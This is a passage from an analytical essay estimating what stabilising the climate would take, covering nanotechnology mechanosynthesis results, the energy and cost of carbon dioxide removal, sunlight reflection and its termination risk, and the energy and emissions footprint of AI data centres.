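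Old equipment also keeps polluting until somebody shuts it down. Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that existing power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if owners ran them for their usual lifetimes. That is more than the remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.7°C. If the economy grew eightfold on clean power, this equipment would be a small part of it but would emit as much as before. A much richer society could easily afford to compensate the owners for shutting it down early, if it chose to.

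### Drexler's proposal and its critics

Neither the yearly doubling nor the solar example needs molecular nanotechnology, but if the technology worked as its supporters hope, it could remove several of these delays. A compact factory could make finished goods from simple chemicals near the people who need them, with far less mining and transport.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the proposal in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. As Foresight Institute summarises, tiny machines working in a vacuum would hold reactive fragments of molecules and add them at exact points on a workpiece. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis, because mechanical positioning determines which atoms bond. The first machines would help build better ones, leading eventually to a desktop "nanofactory" that could make complex products cheaply.

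The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley raised two objections in 2001 to building things with mechanical fingers that control individual atoms. The "fat fingers" problem was that a chemical reaction involves the movement of many neighbouring atoms, and fingers made of atoms would be too big for enough of them to fit. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

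Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring two reactive molecules together in the right position to react through ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler's reply deals with the first objection fairly well, since a tool needn't control every atom if the others have only one easy way to move. The second objection depends on the particular tool and surface, so only experiments could settle it.

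The physicist Richard Jones later argued that heat would make rigid machines of this size shake and surface forces would make them stick together. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who advocate the proposal, called several of these points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers" in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008).

A committee of the US National Research Council took a middle position in 2006. *What is a Nanofactory?*, a page by the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle founded, quotes its findings. The committee thought self-assembling molecules could produce simple materials but probably not large numbers of complex objects, because errors multiply as the number of parts grows. It found no experimental results that could be used to reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of more controlled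 methods, and it recommended doing the experiments.

### What chemists have built since

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, have now done those experiments at a very small scale. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, they placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors.

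Their tools are tall molecules standing on a silicon surface, each carrying two carbon atoms under a cap of iodine. The workpiece, a flat silicon chip, hangs above them. The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to expose a reactive spot, and use a voltage to take the iodine off a tool. They then switch off the voltage and lower the chip in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to it. When they lift the chip, the carbon comes away with it. The process takes place at 4 kelvin, or −269°C.

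The first carbon pair landed correctly in 184 of 197 attempts. The team also arranged 18 carbon atoms in an X and added carbon to carbon, forming short chains. Building two four-atom chains side by side took four operations, with success rates between 84% and 97%. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four without a mistake.

In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) also removed silicon atoms. On bare silicon, their first tool gave the intended result 40–60% of the time, which limited them to about five targeted operations in a row. They then designed another tool, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and it removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They made 100 of those attempts at 77 kelvin, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can maintain.

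In these results the carbon detaches from the tool, which answers the sticky-fingers objection for at least one tool and one surface. The researchers haven't yet demonstrated a manufacturing process. Each tool delivers its carbon once, and they then move the chip to a fresh tool, whereas a nanofactory would have to recharge its tools. They also haven't built a block of diamond, the kind of material Freitas and Merkle want to use, or anything with moving parts.

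### What remains, and whether AI could speed it up

Nanofactory Collaboration lists four abilities that a nanofactory needs: to perform mechanosynthesis, assemble finished parts into machines, run millions of assembly lines in parallel, and design it all with software. The 2026 experiments concern mechanosynthesis.

The third is essential because atoms are so small. A single tool placing one pair of carbon atoms a second would need about 800 trillion years to place a gram of carbon. Even if each tool placed a million pairs a second, making a gram a day would take about 300 billion tools. Carbon capture would involve billions of tonnes, so the tools would have to build more tools.

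Errors would also have to become far rarer. If each operation succeeds 95% of the time, a part that takes 1,000 operations will almost never be made correctly. To have an even chance of success, the machine would have to make fewer than one error in about 1,400 operations, unless it could find and repair its mistakes. Blue and colleagues have taken a first step towards repair by picking up stray silicon atoms with the same tool.

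Freitas and Merkle published their development plan, *Nanofactory Roadmap*, in 2025, but they date the main document "2008/2025", and two related surveys of laboratory equipment are from 2009 and 2010. The plan goes from a simple laboratory workstation to small research nanofactories and then to commercial ones. In *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, Wang estimates that published experiments have demonstrated or strongly implied 60–70% of the early tool requirements. Wang was an early investor in the company, and the figure doesn't cover the later stages, which are probably much harder.

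The company has worked on this since at least 2009, so it took about 17 years to reach 18 carbon atoms. Open Philanthropy found little agreement about whether large-scale manufacturing of this kind is feasible or when it might arrive. The 2026 results justify somewhat more optimism about the basic chemistry, but they are of little use for estimating the cost or speed of a factory.

It may be easier to start with designed proteins, which Drexler suggested in 1981 could lead to the first molecular machines. *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies* argues that AI has reopened this path. AI systems can now predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones, which chemists once found extremely difficult. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes how researchers also fold DNA into chosen shapes for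 medicine and sensors. But proteins and DNA are much softer than diamond, so researchers would still have to use them to build stiffer machines.

AI could shorten the direct route too. A small design change can achieve a lot, as the switch from germanium to carbon shows, and AI could simulate thousands of possible tools before a chemist made one. It could also operate the microscopes and interpret their images all day. Drexler (2015), in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, expected predictable positioning to allow fast cycles of experiments, so progress might speed up once the basic tools worked.

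Measuring reliability would still take a great many trials. Even after 163 successes in a row, the failure rate could be nearly 2%. To show with reasonable confidence that a tool fails less than once in a million operations, researchers would need about three million operations without a failure. At one operation a minute, a single microscope would take almost six years. If researchers first built a thousand microscopes, they could finish the trials in about two days.

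## What stabilising the climate and biosphere would require

However quickly robots or nanofactories could build things, people would still have to end net emissions, lower the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, limit warming in the meantime, and restore damaged ecosystems. Better designs could make this work cheaper, but they can't change how much carbon dioxide the air already holds or how slowly the ocean responds.

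Ending net emissions would mostly require people to emit less. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden et al., 2026) reports that in cost-effective scenarios compatible with the Paris Agreement, emission cuts account for at least 80% of the reduction in net emissions and carbon removal accounts for the rest.

At that point warming roughly stops, but the Earth stays hot. If people also balanced their emissions of other greenhouse gases, such as methane, temperatures would fall by about 0.03–0.04°C a decade, according to *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024). Cooling from 1.8°C of warming to 1.5°C would then take 75 to 100 years. This makes *R*, the Earth's response time in the timing condition, very long. To shorten it, people would have to take carbon dioxide out of the air or reflect sunlight.

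### The carbon arithmetic

The air now contains about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 280 before industrialisation. A common target is 350, the level of the late 1980s. Each part per million weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so reaching that target means lowering the amount in the air by about 620 billion tonnes.

People would have to remove more than that. Oceans, soils and plants have absorbed roughly half of what people have emitted, and they would release some of it as the concentration in the air fell. In the worst case, they would release everything they have absorbed since the late 1980s, and people would have to remove all of their emissions since then, about 1,300 billion tonnes. The true figure is probably lower, because some of that carbon is now deep in the ocean and would take centuries to return.

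All this work would produce fairly modest cooling. If the rule of 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide works equally well in reverse, removing 620 billion tonnes would cool the planet by about 0.3°C, and removing 1,300 billion by about 0.6°C. By the same rule, returning a world heading for 2.5°C of warming to 1.5°C would require removing about 2,200 billion tonnes, according to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research.

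### The energy for removal

Carbon dioxide mixes with air by itself, but separating it again takes energy. The theoretical minimum for each mole is

*W* = *RT* ln(1/*c*)

where *R* is here the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *c* is the fraction of the air that is carbon dioxide. At 300 kelvin and 400 parts per million, this comes to 0.44 gigajoules, or 123 kilowatt-hours, per tonne. Crawford's minimum of 180 kilowatt-hours is higher, probably because it includes compressing the gas for storage.

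Real machines need far more energy. *The inconvenient truth about direct air capture* (Jia and Kirk, 2026) gives a range of 1,500–3,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne of carbon dioxide captured for current systems, or roughly 5 to 11 gigajoules. The table converts such figures into years of the world's present energy use, assumed to be 18 terawatts.

| Energy per tonne | To remove 620 billion tonnes | To remove 1,300 billion tonnes |
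|---|---|---|
| 0.44 gigajoules (theoretical minimum) | 6 months | 1 year |
| 5 gigajoules | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 10 gigajoules | 11 years | 23 years |

Removing 620 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over 30 years with today's machines would take between 18% and 36% of present energy use every year, in addition to existing uses. An economy eight times the present size could spare that much energy, but today's economy would do far better to use the clean electricity to replace fossil fuels. Removing one year's emissions would take between four and a half and nine months of the world's energy supply.

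Better engineering could save a lot of the energy used in direct air capture. *Thermodynamic loss analysis of a liquid-sorbent direct air carbon capture plant* (Long-Innes and Struchtrup, 2022) examines a Carbon Engineering design that would capture a million tonnes of CO2 a year. The plant would need 273 megawatts and waste 252 of them, an efficiency of 7.8%.

Jia and Kirk think air capture at a useful scale is deeply problematic, partly because it takes 10 to 100 times as much energy as capturing carbon dioxide at its source. Physics requires only a small part of that gap. Carbon dioxide is about 250 times as concentrated in chimney gas as in air, but the minimum energy needed to capture it depends on the logarithm of the concentration, so the minimum is only about 3.4 times as high for air. A superintelligence could work on reducing the rest of the gap.

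*Path to Low-Cost Direct Air Capture* (Eisenberger and Realff, 2024) presents the optimistic case. Eisenberger and Realff estimate that capture needs about 400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne, mainly for fans, and just under 4 gigajoules of heat at around 100°C, which a power station might supply as waste. They expect a total cost of under $100 a tonne, and perhaps under $50. They assume that the machines would cost about as much per kilogram as a heavy lorry. This is only a guess, though a reasonable one for mass-produced machines, and Eisenberger co-founded the company whose technology the paper promotes.

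If they are right, the amount of air to be processed is more daunting than the amount of machinery. Removing 620 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, or 31 billion tonnes a year, would take about as much metal and plastic as 39 million lorries. But the machines would have to process about 3,000 tonnes of air for each tonne of carbon dioxide, which adds up to more than a third of the atmosphere.

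Other cost estimates vary widely. In his notes on the subject, Nielsen (2019) compares Carbon Engineering's own estimate of $94–232 a tonne with about $600 from an American Physical Society study and $1,000 from another critic. At $100 a tonne, removing 620 billion tonnes would cost $62 trillion, or about 2% of world output every year for 30 years.

### What people remove now

People remove 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, almost all of it by growing forests. This offsets 5% of gross emissions, which isn't enough to lower the atmospheric concentration. Newer methods, such as air capture and turning plant waste into charcoal for burial in soil, removed only about 2 million tonnes in 2025. At that rate, removing 620 billion tonnes would take about 300,000 years.

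Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Current levels of CDR*, find that air capture removed and stored only about 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. They could verify that spreading crushed rock, the cheap method Crawford favours, removed about 3,800 tonnes, although rock already spread will keep absorbing carbon dioxide for years.

Even these numbers leave out the emissions that carbon removal itself causes. Subtracting the emissions from building and running an air capture plant leaves only 23–90% of the captured carbon dioxide as net removal. In the worst case Smith and colleagues report, producing bioethanol with carbon capture emits 1.68 tonnes for each tonne captured, including emissions from growing the crops and clearing land for them.

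The newer methods are growing by about 40% a year, roughly as fast as solar power has. If that continued, they would reach 31 billion tonnes a year in about 2054 and finish removing 620 billion tonnes in the early 2070s. If capacity instead doubled every year, it would reach 31 billion tonnes a year in 14 years, but removing the rest of the 620 billion tonnes at that rate would take another 18 or 19.

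Past growth forecasts give little reason for confidence. In 2022, companies' plans implied 11 million tonnes of capacity by 2025, more than five times what they achieved. Smith and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to one project in the American Midwest, which suspended its pipeline after local opposition.

Demand for carbon removal is also fragile because removal is a public good. Microsoft alone has bought 82% of the credits for newer kinds of removal, and Edwards and colleagues note that it has recently adjusted the pace of its buying.

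The gas must also be stored. In 2025 Matthew Gidden and colleagues estimated that people could prudently store about 1,460 billion tonnes underground, after excluding places where leaks or earthquakes might be a danger. That is enough to reach 350 parts per million even in the worst case above, but less than the 2,200 billion tonnes in the Skeptical Science example.

### Freitas's two designs

Robert Freitas, an advocate of nanofactories, has proposed two ways of using them to remove carbon dioxide from the air. One, from a 2015 report, is a worldwide network of capture plants that nanofactories would build. It would cost $2.74 trillion a year for ten years, or about $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The atmospheric concentration would fall by about 50 parts per million a decade and approach 300 within 40 years.

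These figures are roughly consistent. Ten years of spending comes to $27.4 trillion, which at $21 a tonne pays for removing about 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Lowering the concentration from 430 to 300 parts per million means reducing the amount in the air by about 1,010 billion tonnes, so the budget covers about 290 billion more to offset what the oceans and land release. If they released everything they had absorbed, people would have to remove about 2,100 billion tonnes, at a cost of about $44 trillion. At 50 parts per million a decade, the reduction would take 26 years, leaving 14 of the 40 years for construction and delays.

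The plan depends heavily on people ending their emissions as well. A fall of 50 parts per million a decade means lowering the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by 39 billion tonnes a year, and people currently emit about 43 billion. If emissions continued at that rate, a network removing 39 billion tonnes a year would do little more than cancel them.

It also assumes very efficient machines. At 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Eisenberger and Realff use, $21 buys about 3 gigajoules, leaving nothing for equipment. The plants would have to use little more than half the energy that current technology needs in the best case, or get their energy much more cheaply. The laws of physics allow this, but the cost estimate depends on nanofactories working and being cheap, and nobody has built one yet.

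The abstract in Foresight Institute's *New Freitas paper* describes an earlier proposal by Freitas for 143 billion "diamond trees", solar-powered machines weighing 20 kilograms each that would turn atmospheric carbon into solid diamond. Together they would cover about 0.1% of the Earth's surface, generate 28.6 terawatts, and clean the air worldwide in about 30 years.

Diamond would be an excellent way to store carbon because it is stable and doesn't leak. The 620 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would become about 48 cubic kilometres of it. But making diamond means reversing the burning of the fuel, which takes at least 9 gigajoules per tonne of carbon dioxide, about 20 times the minimum needed to separate the gas from air. Even a perfectly efficient diamond tree would use about as much energy per tonne as a fairly inefficient capture plant does today.

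The power supply would still be sufficient. At perfect efficiency, 28.6 terawatts could turn about 96 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year into diamond, or 2,900 billion in 30 years. Returning the air to 280 parts per million would mean removing between 1,200 and 2,500 billion tonnes, so the trees could lose up to half their energy and still finish roughly on time. The machines would weigh 2.9 billion tonnes in total, about a year and a half of the world's steel production.

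Peter's (2010) only complaint in *Diamond Trees for Carbon Sequestration*, a post on a stock market speculator's blog, was that Freitas was too optimistic about the falling cost of solar power. Solar power has since become so cheap that this is now among the smaller problems. Controlling the machines is a bigger one. The air holds about 3,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and machines working at full power could in principle remove most of it within a few decades, which would kill the plants that other life depends on for food. Freitas calls the machines "tropostats" because they would hold the air at a chosen composition, but someone would have to choose that composition and be able to switch the machines off.

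### Reflecting sunlight in the meantime

Carbon removal is slow even in optimistic plans, so people who want to limit warming sooner usually turn to reflecting sunlight. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites estimates that governments could develop and deploy sunlight reflection in about ten years, for as little as several billion dollars a year. Mirrors in space would have a similar effect but cost several trillion dollars. Temperatures would respond quickly enough that people might be able to stop an ice sheet from collapsing after scientists had foreseen it.

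Crops might benefit at first from the extra carbon dioxide without the extra heat. But total rainfall would decline, and some countries could lose water while others gained it. The particles would also damage the ozone layer, leading to more skin cancer, and make the sky whiter. Carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep dissolving into the sea, so the oceans would keep acidifying, harming corals and shellfish.

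Sunlight-reflecting particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them until people had dealt with the carbon dioxide. A programme that held warming at 1.5°C instead of 1.8°C would have to offset 0.3°C of warming. Removing 31 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would cool the planet by about 0.14°C a decade, so the programme could end after roughly 20 years. With net-zero emissions alone, it would have to continue for most of a century.

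Supporters of such a temporary programme call it "peak-shaving". Schleussner and colleagues warn that if the climate turned out to be more sensitive than expected, or emissions failed to fall, a programme that governments had planned for a few decades could commit people to several centuries of both reflecting sunlight and removing carbon dioxide.

### The double catastrophe

Baum and colleagues analyse the danger that a collapse could interrupt sunlight reflection. Reflection only masks warming, as Parker (2018) explains, so temperatures would rebound if it stopped. In simulations, they rise by about 2°C a decade, more than seven times the present rate.

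In normal times people would have every reason to keep the aircraft flying. Only a disaster that stopped everyone able to fly them would end the programme. Baum and colleagues think that even the Second World War would not have ended a programme shared by many countries, because it left the United States and others with their industry intact. The disasters they have in mind are a severe pandemic or a large nuclear war. A programme run by one small country could fail much more easily, but it would probably hide less warming, and other countries could take over and phase it out gradually.

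The survivors of a global collapse would already be short of fuel and fertiliser. The climate would then change so fast that the right crop for a region might be different every few years, and nobody would have the forecasts or seeds to keep up. After a nuclear war, smoke might first make the world much colder, followed by rapid heating as the smoke and the particles cleared. Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction, but they call this part of their analysis a crude first attempt. That seems fair, because nobody has studied how a collapsed society would cope with such warming.

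Their rule is to reflect sunlight only if doing so lowers the total chance of permanently losing advanced civilisation. Whether a programme meets this test depends on how long it lasts. At the 0.5% yearly risk of nuclear war used earlier, the chance of a war is 63% over two centuries but only 14% over 30 years. Suppose that any such war would stop the programme and that climate change alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently ending civilisation, as Ord estimated. A 30-year programme that removed this climate risk completely would then be worthwhile only if the resulting sudden warming added less than 0.7 percentage points to the chance that a war led to permanent ruin. Nobody can estimate that number nearly precisely enough. The rule also gives no weight to preventing a collapse from which people would recover, which may be the strongest reason to reflect sunlight.

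*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* mentions that the rebound might also push the Atlantic circulation past its tipping point. It notes that researchers still disagree about how serious and how manageable a sudden stop would be.

This stopgap might delay collapse while people wait for a superintelligence, which lengthens *C*. But if collapse still came first, perhaps for unrelated reasons, the survivors would also face the warming it had hidden. Cutting emissions during the wait makes this risk much smaller, because there is less warming to hide.

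### What cooling would not bring back

Climate models suggest that large-scale carbon removal could largely reverse many of the changes to the climate if the world hasn't crossed certain thresholds (*Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions*). The deep ocean and frozen soils would recover much more slowly.

Schleussner and colleagues studied whether the world can rely on exceeding 1.5°C of warming and returning to it later. They took a scenario that reaches net-zero carbon dioxide in 2060, with warming close to 1.5°C on a middle estimate, and ran it through a simple climate model 2,237 times with different plausible settings. For each run in which warming exceeded 1.5°C, they calculated how much carbon dioxide people would have to remove to bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100. The amount was between zero and 400 billion tonnes in half of the runs,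 and higher in a quarter. They conclude that the world should prepare to remove several hundred billion tonnes in case warming is higher than expected. That capacity would not be available for this purpose if people were already using it to make up for slow emission cuts.

Returning to the old global temperature also wouldn't restore every regional climate. In one of two detailed models, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled for a while as the planet warmed, then warmed again as the Atlantic circulation recovered.

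Sea-level rise is the clearest example of a lasting loss. Each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres to the rise by 2300, on top of about 80 centimetres that would happen anyway. The worst outcomes are about three times as high. In *Committed sea-level rise under the Paris Agreement*, no scenario that passed 1.5°C had a middle estimate below 1.2 metres. A rescue that shortened the time above 1.5°C from 100 years to 50 would avoid about 20 centimetres, which would help coastal cities but still leave them facing most of the rise.

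Mountain glaciers take centuries to regrow, according to *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C*. As they regrew, they would hold back water as ice, so some rivers could have less water than before. Stabilising the climate would also not undo deaths from heatwaves, or make up for the years people spent in countries kept poorer by repeated disasters.

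Extinction is permanent in a stricter sense. A superintelligence might recreate an animal from preserved DNA, but many species disappear before anyone has described them, let alone frozen a sample. Some animals also learn migration routes and hunting methods from their elders, and a recreated whale would have no elders to teach it.

### Restoring ecosystems

Where species survive, restoration mostly requires land and time. Forests often grow back by themselves when farmers leave, and Smith and colleagues count this regrowth as carbon removal. Nielsen quotes figures from the US National Academies suggesting that forests could absorb 2.5–9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at $15–50 a tonne, and 570–1,125 billion tonnes in total. In theory, that total is about enough to lower atmospheric carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million, but this would take at least 70 years, and fires or droughts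 could release the carbon again.

Some tree-planting plans overestimate how much carbon trees can store. Foresight Institute's *Healing the Planet* (2019), a report on a workshop about nanotechnology and the environment, describes a proposal by the investor Tom Chi to plant 20 billion trees a year with drones, at $80 million a year. The trees would cover an area the size of Brazil, possibly on permafrost, and remove about a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 50 years. Each hectare would have to hold about 320 tonnes of carbon, more than most tropical rainforests hold in their trees and several times what a typical northern forest does.

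Planting trees in the wrong place can also do harm. *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways* warns that people often mistake natural grasslands and savannahs for damaged forest. Planting trees there drives out native species and dries up streams, and it can add to warming because a dark forest absorbs more sunlight than grass. Crops grown for fuel and carbon storage compete for the same land. A programme that used every available hectare to remove carbon could therefore stabilise the climate while making the biosphere poorer.

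Technology could help most by reducing the land that people need. Chi also wanted robot farms that use a thirtieth of the land and a tenth of the water, along with meat grown from cells. The thirtyfold reduction looks unrealistic for ordinary field crops, because plants can use only a limited share of the sunlight that falls on them. Much smaller gains would still matter a great deal, since freeing less than a fifth of the world's farmland would release an area the size of Brazil. The owners would then have to leave that land alone rather than grow more food for export or build on it.

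### The conditions for a rescue

Suppose, generously, that a superintelligence arrives in 2032 and people put it to work at once. Emissions fall steadily to zero by 2044. Robots double the capacity for carbon removal every year, from the 8 million tonnes that Smith and colleagues expect around 2030 to about 31 billion tonnes by 2044. Warming then peaks at around 1.7°C and falls by 0.14°C a decade, returning to 1.5°C in about 2058 and to 1°C in about 2094. Schleussner and colleagues think the long-term risk of irreversible change becomes much smaller below 1°C.

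Even with an industrial explosion, *R* could be 14 to 50 years, depending on how much cooling it takes to prevent collapse. Another doubling of capacity would take only a year and would halve the remaining time, but the machines would then need 10 to 20 terawatts, compared with the 18 the whole world uses now. That energy has to be clean and additional. A capture plant that got 8.6 gigajoules per tonne from burning coal would emit about 0.8 tonnes of CO₂ for each tonne it captured.

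Reducing warming to 1°C would also mean removing about 1,560 billion tonnes of CO2, slightly more than Gidden and colleagues' prudent limit for underground storage. People would have to accept riskier sites, store some of the carbon in forests, or find a way to turn it into a solid.

The work must be funded long after the emergency seems to be over, in this example for half a century. If people also cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, they can't safely stop until enough carbon dioxide has been removed to keep temperatures down without it. Stabilisation therefore requires institutions that outlast many governments, or a superintelligence that people can trust to continue the work on its own.

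Restoring the biosphere would also require surviving species or preserved samples to work from. Protected habitats, seed banks and frozen tissue samples cost very little compared with the trillions of dollars for carbon removal, but they help only species that are still alive when people set them up.

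## How much AI development adds to the damage

Building a superintelligence takes electricity, water and minerals. If this did enough damage, it could bring collapse nearer before the superintelligence could repair anything. So far the direct damage is much too small for that, but it is growing quickly, and some of the gas plants that companies plan to build for AI could run for decades.

### What data centres use

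Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than in 2024, and about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours in the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). Data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity than the year before.

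*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues at the United Nations University, estimates the carbon, water and land footprints of AI's electricity use. It multiplies the electricity used by the average footprints of a kilowatt-hour. The table gives these estimates, and the last column compares them with world totals.

| | 2025 | 2030 | Rough share of world total in 2030 |
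|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centres (terawatt-hours) | 448 | 945 | 3% |
| Electricity, AI only (terawatt-hours) | 93 | 378 | 1% |
| Greenhouse gases (million tonnes) | 189 | 399 | 0.7% |
| Water for generating the electricity (trillion litres) | 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.2% |
| Land for generating the electricity (square kilometres) | 6,900 | 14,500 | 0.01% |
| Electronic waste from AI (million tonnes) | no estimate | up to 2.5 | 3% |

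The 945 terawatt-hours come from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of a 2025 report, so they don't independently confirm the agency's latest forecasts. In April 2026 the agency expected 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. By November it expected about 1,000 (Stenlund, *Ny prognos*, 2026). The research firm Gartner expects over 1,200 (IANS, *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026*, 2026). World electricity use should reach 33,600 terawatt-hours in 2030 (Down To Earth, *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*), so data centres would use roughly 3–4% of it.

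Hattiangadi and colleagues write that AI's energy demand will reach 3% of global consumption by 2030. That figure is the share of global electricity used by all data centres, not just those running AI. Data centres' share of all the energy people use is about 0.6%.

Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less reliable. The energy research firm BloombergNEF raised its 2035 forecast for American data centres by 83% in about seven months, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). BloombergNEF now expects data centres worldwide to use 2,354 terawatt-hours in 2035, or 7% of all electricity.

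The estimates by Aczel and colleagues are probably somewhat high. They assume that a kilowatt-hour will cause as much pollution in 2030 as it did in 2025, although power grids are getting cleaner. They also use world averages, while nearly half of all data centres are in the United States, where generating electricity takes far less water than average. But their water figure leaves out what data centres use for cooling on site, and their carbon figure leaves out emissions from making the chips.

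Some of their comparisons also make the quantities sound more alarming than they are. They say the water needed in 2030 would meet the minimum domestic needs of everyone in sub-Saharan Africa. But that minimum is only 20 litres per person a day, and farms and factories use most of the world's water.

The local effects can still be serious. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households combined, and the grid operator stopped approving new ones around Dublin until 2028. A Microsoft complex in the Netherlands used 84 million litres of water during a drought, compared with earlier estimates of 12–20 million. Mining cobalt and lithium for the hardware can pollute rivers, and badly handled electronic waste exposes people to lead and mercury.

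None of this comes close to causing an industrial collapse. Ten years of emissions at the 2030 level would add about 4 billion tonnes, which the world now emits in less than four weeks. At the electricity use that BloombergNEF expects in 2035, with no improvement in the grid, ten years would add about two months' worth of current global emissions. The race to build AGI could hasten a climate tipping point, as Hattiangadi and colleagues warn, but on these figures only by weeks or months.

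Giving up the pursuit of superintelligence would not avoid all of these emissions either. Aczel and colleagues estimate that answering users takes 80–90% of AI's energy, and that training a model like GPT-5 takes about 100 gigawatt-hours, or 0.02% of what data centres use in a year. Newer models may take much more, but even running a one-gigawatt data centre at full power for 100 days would use only 2.4 terawatt-hours.

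### Where the extra power comes from

Average emissions per kilowatt-hour can be a misleading guide to the emissions a new data centre adds. Wind farms and nuclear plants are mostly running already, so the grid operator has to get the extra electricity from plants with spare capacity, which often burn gas or coal. Over several years, the added emissions depend on which new plants companies build and which old ones they keep open.

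A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts causes about 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year if the extra power comes from an efficient gas plant. The figure is nearly 900,000 tonnes if the power comes from coal, and very little if it comes from new solar panels and batteries.

Moving data centres to a country with clean electricity doesn't necessarily reduce emissions. Sweden's electricity produces about 90% less carbon dioxide per unit than the world average, but a data centre there might use hydropower that Sweden would otherwise have exported. Power stations in Germany or Poland would then burn more coal or gas to replace it.

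In the United States, data centre developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants. According to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), these plants would emit 345 million tonnes a year if companies built all of them. That is almost as much as the 350 million tonnes the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2035.

BloombergNEF also says the plants would increase emissions by an amount equal to 10% of the American power sector's, but 345 million tonnes is closer to a quarter. The 10% figure may include only the increase over what the grid would have emitted.

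Companies probably won't build all of these plants. Satellite images show that developers have begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the projects, and gas turbines are in short supply. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. If the plants ran two-thirds of the time and emitted half a tonne per megawatt-hour, their emissions would total about 45–80 million tonnes a year.

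The long life of gas plants is a bigger worry. Many developers intend to use gas only until they get a grid connection, but once they have paid for a plant, it may be cheaper to keep running it. Utilities are keeping old plants open too. The owners of a coal plant in Clover, Virginia, have postponed its closure until 2045 as demand from data centres grows.

Data centres can also bring new clean power onto the grid. In a power purchase agreement, a company promises to buy a project's electricity for many years, which helps the developer borrow the money to build it. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) forecasts record additions of clean power in the United States, driven by data centres and tax credits, even as gas competes to supply the same customers.

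These agreements help only if they lead to power that nobody would otherwise have produced. Microsoft's 2024 agreement to buy electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island meets this condition, because the owner is reopening the reactor to supply it. Buying the output of an existing wind farm mostly changes which buyer can claim to use wind power.

A data centre with a solar contract may still run on gas at night. Google has bought enough renewable electricity to match its yearly use since 2017, but it reports that only about two-thirds of its electricity in 2024 was carbon-free when measured hour by hour.

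Governments can reduce the damage with better rules. Ireland lets new data centres bring their own gas plants but requires them to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. Many American regions have no such requirement.

Data centres also compete with the rest of the transition for transformers, cables and grid connections. Stenlund reports that in Texas, Virginia, Finland and Britain, the projects waiting to connect would together need more power than present peak demand. Many will never be built. When an Ohio utility made applicants commit money in advance, its queue shrank from over 30 gigawatts to 13. But data centres that are never built can still delay other projects in the same queue, such as a heat-pump factory.

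### Why efficiency may not reduce the total

AI's total electricity use keeps rising, although the IEA reports that the energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI answered every conventional internet search with simple text, it would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of the electricity data centres use.

One possible reason is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it. Suppose a new chip halves the energy per task. If people then run 50% more tasks, total energy use falls by a quarter instead of a half. If they run three times as many tasks, it rises by 50%. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this kind of overall increase in the nineteenth century, after more efficient engines had led England to burn more coal.

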